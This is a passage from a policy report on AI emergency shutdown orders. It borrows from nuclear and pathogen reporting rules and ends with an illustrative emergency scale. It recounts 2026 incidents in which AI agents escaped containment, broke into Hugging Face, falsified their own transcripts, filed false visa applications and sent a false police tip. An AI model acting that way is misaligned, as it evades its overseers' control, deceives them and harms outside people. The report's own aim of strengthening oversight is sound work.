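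Mistaken orders would be common even with good investigators, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose officials examine 100 suspected emergencies, two of which are real, and they confirm 95 percent of the real ones and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the rest. If they issued an order in every confirmed case, they would issue an average of 1.9 justified orders and 4.9 mistaken ones, so about 72 percent of their orders would be mistakes.

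The amount of service lost to mistaken orders depends on how long each order lasts. If each mistaken order lasted 18 days, like the controls in June, they would add up to 88 days of lost service a year. If each lapsed after two days unless officials produced better evidence, the total would be about ten days. Requiring more evidence for the initial order would also reduce the number of mistakes, but officials would then miss some real emergencies.

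A domestic order has no direct effect on a model run abroad or on copies of weights that are already public. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and software has few. Officials could still order large American cloud companies to stop hosting a public model, which would remove much of the computing available to it, but they could do little about a copy on a private server in another country. Wasinger and Yang's firewall is meant to address this, but it would require the government to inspect or block a large amount of ordinary traffic. They acknowledge the danger of censorship and would restrict the firewall by law to imminent catastrophic threats.

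### What a statute would have to settle

Existing and proposed powers differ most in what officials must prove and how long an order lasts.

| Question | Order of June 12 | AI Kill Switch Act (July 13 draft) | EU AI Act | Wasinger and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Commerce's own evaluation | A finding that a listed incident has occurred | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Independent proof of an imminent existential threat |
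| Scope | Two models, all foreign nationals | A large developer's system; proportionate steps | A model on the EU market | Specific computing operations |
| Duration | Until Commerce withdrew it | No limit | No fixed limit | Automatic expiry; length not given |
| Appeal | Negotiation or a lawsuit | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | A hearing, then the EU's courts | Compulsory review by courts and Congress |
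| Compensation | None known | None | None | Not discussed |

The standard of evidence could rise the longer an order lasts. A reasonable belief that AI agents are inside someone else's systems should be enough for a pause of a day or two, because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose. To extend the order, officials should have to show a judge clear evidence that the danger continues.

Congress would have to decide whether the power covers models in training and internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents happened. It could cover them without adopting the draft's broad triggers, for example by limiting orders to cases where an agent has entered an outside system or is about to. The statute should also let officials exempt hospitals and similar customers from the start, because in June the organizations defending critical infrastructure waited two weeks for their exemption.

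Shutdown orders could combine speed with independent review, as US surveillance law does. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize foreign-intelligence wiretapping immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if the judge refuses. Seven days is probably too long for a widely used model, but a judge on call could rule within two. Customers should also be able to challenge the order before that judge. The Kill Switch Act allows only the company under the order to appeal, and a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government may choose not to.

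Compensation has received the least attention. Paying a developer whose own negligence caused the emergency would reward carelessness. But if an alarm turns out to be false, the developer and its customers have borne losses for everyone else's safety. The US government compensates farmers for poultry it destroys to contain bird flu, partly so that they will report sick birds early. Similarly, a developer that expected compensation for a mistaken shutdown would have less reason to keep quiet about a suspected problem. If the government had to pay for mistaken orders, officials would also have a reason to lift them promptly.

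## What AI emergency protocols can borrow from nuclear and pathogen rules

Governments have spent decades writing emergency rules for other dual-use technologies, which have both civilian uses and uses that can cause mass harm. The rules for nuclear plants and for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens specify what counts as an emergency, whom to call and how quickly. AI developers could adopt many of these rules with little change, but others depend on conditions that don't hold for AI.

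### Four classes and a 15-minute clock

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sorts emergencies into four classes. NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines each class by the condition of the plant and the actions that declaring it triggers.

| Class | Condition of the plant | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Safety may have slipped, or there is a security threat; no release that needs outside action is expected | Staff stand ready and begin handling information systematically |
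| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could; any release should be far below federal limits for protecting the public | Emergency staff stand by; outside authorities get updates |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will; releases beyond the site should stay below the limits | Response centers fill, monitoring teams go out and evacuation staff take their posts |
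| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, or attackers have taken physical control from the staff | Officials begin protecting the public in ways they planned beforehand |

Most declarations are minor. In 2013, US nuclear plants declared 29 unusual events, three alerts and nothing more serious, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Plants and officials therefore get some practice using the system during events that threaten nobody.

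Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, each nuclear plant has emergency action levels, so operators don't have to judge severity from scratch. These levels are preset conditions, such as a certain pressure inside the containment building, that put the plant in a particular emergency class. The company agrees on the first set with state and local authorities, and the NRC approves it. The company then reviews the levels with the state and local authorities every year.

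If instruments show at 2:00 that the plant has passed one of these levels, the operators must declare the emergency by 2:15. They may not delay declaring while they try to fix the problem. The company must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. It must call the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. Within an hour of declaring an alert or anything worse, it must also switch on a data link that sends live readings to the NRC. While the event lasts, it must immediately report any worsening and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood."

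Developers should copy this clock's starting point. It starts when the readings are available to the operators, whether or not they recognize what the readings mean. California's deadline for AI incidents, by contrast, runs from discovery. Under a nuclear-style rule, OpenAI's clock would have started no later than June 27, when responders had access to the agents' message board. The duty to report behavior nobody understands would also suit control incidents well.

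Plants must report many lesser events within one, four or eight hours. For example, an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor requires a call within four hours. The one-hour telephone rule dates from February 1980 (NRC, 1980), 11 months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The rules came to require too many reports, and NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back those on events with little or no safety significance. Legislators writing a near-miss rule for AI will probably also set the first threshold wrong, so they should schedule a review from the start.

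Every two years, each plant has to exercise its own emergency plan, and state and local authorities have to exercise theirs. The company sends the NRC its scenario at least 60 days ahead. Over eight years, the scenarios must include an armed attack, a rapid jump to one of the two highest emergency classes, and an event with little or no release, which tests whether staff overreact. The company has to correct every weakness an exercise exposes, and it may have to hold another exercise if the first was unsatisfactory. Its plan also has to describe the criteria for resuming operation after an accident. If OpenAI had published such criteria before its September pause, outsiders could have compared them with what it did.

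Nuclear planning zones are much less useful for AI emergencies. Plans for a large reactor generally cover a zone of about 10 miles for exposure to the plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. An AI agent can reach a server on another continent as easily as one next door, so a developer can't use distance to identify the people it might have to warn. Fixed zones are also becoming harder to justify for reactors. NRC (2026) proposed in July to let companies fit the zones to each plant's design. The proposal appears to have still been pending in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same executive order.

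### A scale for the public and a treaty for the neighbors

Responders use the four classes to decide what to do, while countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event was. Experts convened by an OECD agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, developed the scale in 1990, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009).

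The IAEA's *INES* lists seven levels: anomaly, incident, serious incident, accident with local consequences, accident with wider consequences, serious accident and major accident. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, so level 7 is roughly a million times as severe as level 1. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7.

NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* explains that US plants don't have to use this scale when they notify anyone of an event. The NRC rates the more significant events itself and passes the ratings to the IAEA. It makes sense to keep emergency classes separate from these ratings because ratings can change long after people have had to act. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 and raised it to 7 a month later, but the evacuation could not wait for the final rating. AI needs the same separation because a developer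 has to choose an emergency class within minutes, while a public rating can wait until investigators know what the agents did.

A tenfold scale for AI would be falsely precise, however. Nuclear experts can measure radioactive releases and radiation doses, but no common unit covers a stolen password, a false police tip and an interrupted hospital service. Officials could still rank AI incidents by seriousness without claiming to know how much worse one is than another.

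Countries also needed a way to warn one another. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbors, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant discovered the contamination two days later. That September, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which came into force a month later. It applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. It must then send the time, place and nature of the accident, the assumed or established cause, the weather forecast, and a prediction of how the release will behave. Each country names a contact point available at all hours.

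An AI treaty could adopt most of this. Instead of the weather forecast, a government would send the task the agents were working on, the systems they had reached and the addresses they were using, which would help another country predict and block the agents' next steps. The phrase "assumed or established cause" lets a government report before it knows what went wrong. The new channel between Washington and Beijing will need the permanent contact point most.

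The convention's border-crossing trigger would work badly for AI, though. Most reactor accidents never affect another country, so one that does is likely to be serious. But agents on the internet cross borders all the time. In June, an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal without causing anything like an international emergency. A trigger for AI would have to depend mainly on the harm another country might suffer.

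An AI treaty modeled on the convention would also share some of its weaknesses. The convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the country with the accident judges whether its neighbors are at risk. It also binds governments, not companies. Australia waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI, and a duty on the US government to notify Australia could have shortened that wait only if the US government had known before Australia did. Countries therefore need domestic reporting rules for companies before a treaty like this can do much.

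### Theft, loss and release in pathogen laboratories

The US government keeps a list of roughly 60 "select agents", which are viruses, bacteria and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run together. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also have an incident response plan and practice it at least once a year.

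If a laboratory discovers a theft or loss, it must immediately tell the program and law enforcement, then file a full report within seven days, even if it has already found the missing material. It must also call immediately about a release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers, such as a sealed cabinet, even if nobody falls ill. For example, if a researcher pricks a finger through a glove with a contaminated needle, the laboratory reports it that day.

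AI legislation could most usefully copy this part of the pathogen rules. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, but it would have been reportable within its first minutes under a rule that made escape from containment reportable in itself. The same rule would have covered the incident in May when OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

In practice, reporting has been patchy. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory that handled select agents. The university did not report the infection for more than a year, and did so only after an activist group asked for its records. It later paid a $1 million fine. In 2014, a CDC flu laboratory learned that it had sent out a sample contaminated with the dangerous H5N1 bird flu virus, but the agency's leadership did not hear about it for about six weeks. The CDC helps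 run the program that receives such reports. In 2016, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the program had identified ten cases from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen, and the auditors found another 11. A year later, they criticized the program for not being fully independent of the laboratories it inspects.

These failures resemble those of AI developers in 2026. In the CDC's case, as at OpenAI in May and June, some staff knew of the problem but did not tell the people who could act. The Texas A&M incident became public because an outsider could request records. A strict deadline did not solve either problem.

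The select agent rules also cover only listed pathogens, and the list changes. In January 2025, the government removed the main species of *Brucella*, the bacterium from the Texas A&M case, partly because the rules were hindering research on it. A similar infection today might not be reportable under those rules. A list of dangerous AI models would go out of date much faster, since developers release new models every few weeks. Rules for AI should instead apply to any model above a certain level of ability, or to any agent with certain tools.

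### Reviewing experiments before they start

Some pathogen work needs approval in advance. The select agent rules restrict a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Separate funding policies, which grew partly out of disputes like the one over the H5N1 papers, cover research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Under a policy issued in May 2024, researchers would first screen their own proposals, a committee at their institution would check them, and the funding agency would review the riskiest.

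That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. Until a new policy was ready, the order suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen better at causing disease or spreading. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The White House had 120 days to produce the replacement but missed the September deadline. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, and some scientists complained that they couldn't tell which experiments the order covered.

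Review before an experiment would suit AI well, because most of the 2026 incidents began in training or testing. The October federal practices already call for senior leaders to accept the risk before a run starts. Developers could improve on this by having people outside the project check the researcher's own assessment, as institutional committees do for pathogen research. But the government enforces much of the pathogen system by threatening to withhold grants. Frontier developers pay for most of their research with revenue and investment, so they would lose little money by ignoring a similar threat. The events of May 2025 also show the risk of canceling one set of rules before finishing the next.

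### Where the analogies break down

Nuclear and pathogen rules depend on four conditions: regulators can count the dangerous material, it stays on licensed sites, an escape leaves physical signs, and regulators know about as much as the companies they oversee.

Uranium is easy to count, and the Code of Federal Regulations required the company running federal uranium enrichment plants to report any loss of nuclear material, beyond normal operating losses, within an hour of discovering it. An inventory can reveal stolen uranium, but it would show nothing missing after someone copied a model's weights, because the original stays complete. Pathogens fall in between because a tiny sample can grow into a large one, so laboratories also record who has entered a room and opened a freezer. Even so, in 2014 government staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room where they had probably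 been since the 1950s. Developers should keep similar access records and rely less on counting, though they can still count the copies they run themselves, as OpenAI does with Control Room.

Licensing works for reactors because a reactor can't operate secretly or move. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* makes a new reactor's first operating license depend on a finding about its emergency plans. Frontier training is similar in that it needs enormous data centers that only a few companies can afford, so a government could require an approved emergency plan before a large training run. Once the weights exist, however, they can run on far smaller machines almost anywhere, so a license would do nothing about a stolen copy, though it would help prevent a badly prepared test.

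The comparison is weakest on physical evidence. Radiation sets off detectors in other countries even if nobody admits to an accident, and it can't alter the readings. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it had found, and some of the agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Emergency action levels for AI would therefore have to use signals that the agent can't change, such as protected network logs or the use of a canary password. A complete software log can, however, show each action to the second, while engineers at Fukushima had to guess at the state of the damaged cores.

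The NRC has more than 2,000 employees, stations inspectors at every operating plant and spends close to $1 billion a year, most of it from fees on the industry. CAISI has $10 million. Expertise is another problem, because the people who best understand a frontier model's behavior work for its developer. Charging developers fees would help with money, but an agency would still struggle to match the salaries developers pay. Expertise also isn't enough by itself. Japan had knowledgeable nuclear regulators before Fukushima, but a parliamentary commission concluded that the industry had captured them.

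AI incidents can also develop faster, but this is less of a problem than it seems because reactors shut down before the 15-minute declaration. When readings cross a limit, control rods drop into the core within seconds without anyone's approval, and staff classify the event afterwards. Developers should likewise have systems halt automatically, then declare an emergency. If OpenAI's alert at 12:03 on July 19 had met a preset action level, the nuclear deadlines would have required a call to the government by 13:18, more than four hours before anyone stopped the agents.

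### The coordination gap

Even a developer with good internal rules depends on what other organizations do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm through tests and release conditions, and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention fails. Prevention that works 99 percent of the time still fails eventually, and companies and governments would then have the important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

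The paper attributes this neglect to incentives. Everyone benefits from an industry that can absorb a shock, but the company that slows a release or pays for standby staff bears the cost. Uncertainty makes this worse. The paper cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know where the danger threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate. Developers likewise disagree about how much risk is acceptable and don't know what their competitors would do in an emergency.

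Mengesha takes three mechanisms from other fields. The first is commitments made in advance, as in the International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The second is shared protocols, such as the IAEA's event scale, which gives "serious incident" the same meaning in every country that uses it. The third is standing venues, as in US critical infrastructure, where a federal agency is responsible for each sector and regularly meets the companies in it.

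The paper proposes combining these in a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. An independent panel with changing members would choose the scenarios, and the detailed plans could stay confidential.

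Suppose the scenario is a developer's agents running on rented servers abroad. The developer files a plan to ask the cloud company to switch off the servers within 30 minutes, but the cloud company plans to act only on a court order. In its plan, CISA assumes the developer has already contacted the victims, while the developer assumes CISA will do so. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but reading all three together takes little effort and shows that the agents would keep running and nobody would call the victims.

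The 2026 incidents partly support the diagnosis. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had evidence that the other needed, and a standing channel might have let them connect it several days sooner. But a public registry would not fix the delays that arose inside a single company, as when the OpenAI staff who responded on July 5 did not know what their colleagues had already seen. The paper also describes developers' promises to halt as firm. That is hard to defend after Anthropic withdrew its promise in February, and the withdrawal is a good argument for the bonds.

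Mengesha acknowledges that the borrowed mechanisms fit AI imperfectly. AI harms don't fall into neat categories, there is less time to respond, and nuclear and health officials built trust over decades that AI governance doesn't have. Companies might also file impressive plans that they can't carry out, or treat filing as sufficient preparation. Mengesha still argues for setting up an imperfect system now rather than waiting for a perfect one. It could start within one country or between two, which seems achievable because there are so few frontier developers.

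### An illustrative emergency scale for AI

The illustrative scale below adapts the four nuclear classes for AI control incidents. No government has adopted it. Outsiders would use these classes to know what to expect, while a developer's own staff would follow the severity levels suggested earlier for its incident plan. Misuse and stolen weights would need separate triggers. The immediate notice that pathogen laboratories give would be a good model for stolen weights.

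| Class | Preset trigger | Who must hear, counted from the declaration | What starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | An agent crosses a limit inside the developer's systems, or a monitor fails while agents are running | One government contact, within 8 hours | The developer pauses the agents involved and saves the logs |
| Alert | An agent gains internet access or administrator control that it was not given, or misuses an outside service that is open to the public | The same contact, within 1 hour | The developer halts the run; CAISSI puts a tester on call |
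| External emergency | An agent gets past an outside system's access controls, or puts someone outside the company at risk | Victims and the government, within 15 minutes | The developer halts related runs; CISA helps the victims |
| General emergency | Agents keep running where the developer can't stop them, or the harm is severe or still spreading | The public and affected countries as well, immediately | Network operators block the agents; hospitals and similar services switch to fallbacks |

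The developer would have 15 minutes to declare an emergency after the evidence reached its staff, as at a nuclear plant. Three events from 2026 show how the scale might work.

| Event | Likely class | Case for a lower class | Case for a higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's responders find the agents' message board, June 27 | Unusual event | The agents were allowed to use the service that carried the messages | Agents had reached the internet a month earlier |
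| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | External emergency | None that is convincing | Agents entered several companies' systems, and OpenAI did not know that it had anything to stop |
| An Anthropic agent files 20 visa applications, May and August | Alert | The form was public, and nobody processed the applications | The agent gave false information to a government |

How the June case would be classified depends on whose knowledge counts. A nuclear plant's readings arrive in one control room, while a developer's evidence is scattered among teams. Based only on what the June responders knew, the case was an unusual event. If the rule counted everything anyone at OpenAI had seen, the company should have declared an alert in late May. The second version is stricter and occasionally unfair, since a company could miss the deadline without any one person being at fault, but it would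 give companies a strong reason to collect their internal alerts in one place.

The dispute over how to classify the Hugging Face breach is about the words "can't stop them". OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack but didn't know it needed to. If not knowing counted as being unable, every undetected intrusion would become a general emergency in hindsight, and the highest class would soon lose its meaning. "Still spreading" is a better argument for the higher class, because agents were moving between Hugging Face's servers and had also entered other services. Officials would need to set a threshold for spread, such as a third organization affected, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

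The visa applications raise the question of whether an event should be classed by what happened or by what could have happened. An agent filling in a public form is embarrassing but not dangerous. Another Anthropic agent did something technically similar when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a channel open to the public, but that tip could have brought armed officers to someone's door, so it would be an external emergency on this scale.

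In all three cases, it also matters who may declare an emergency. At a nuclear plant the operator declares it, because the operator sees the instruments. Under the nuclear rule, Hugging Face would have had no right to declare an emergency, even though it recognized an attack by autonomous agents about a week before OpenAI did. An AI emergency scale should let victims declare too, even when they can't yet name the developer.
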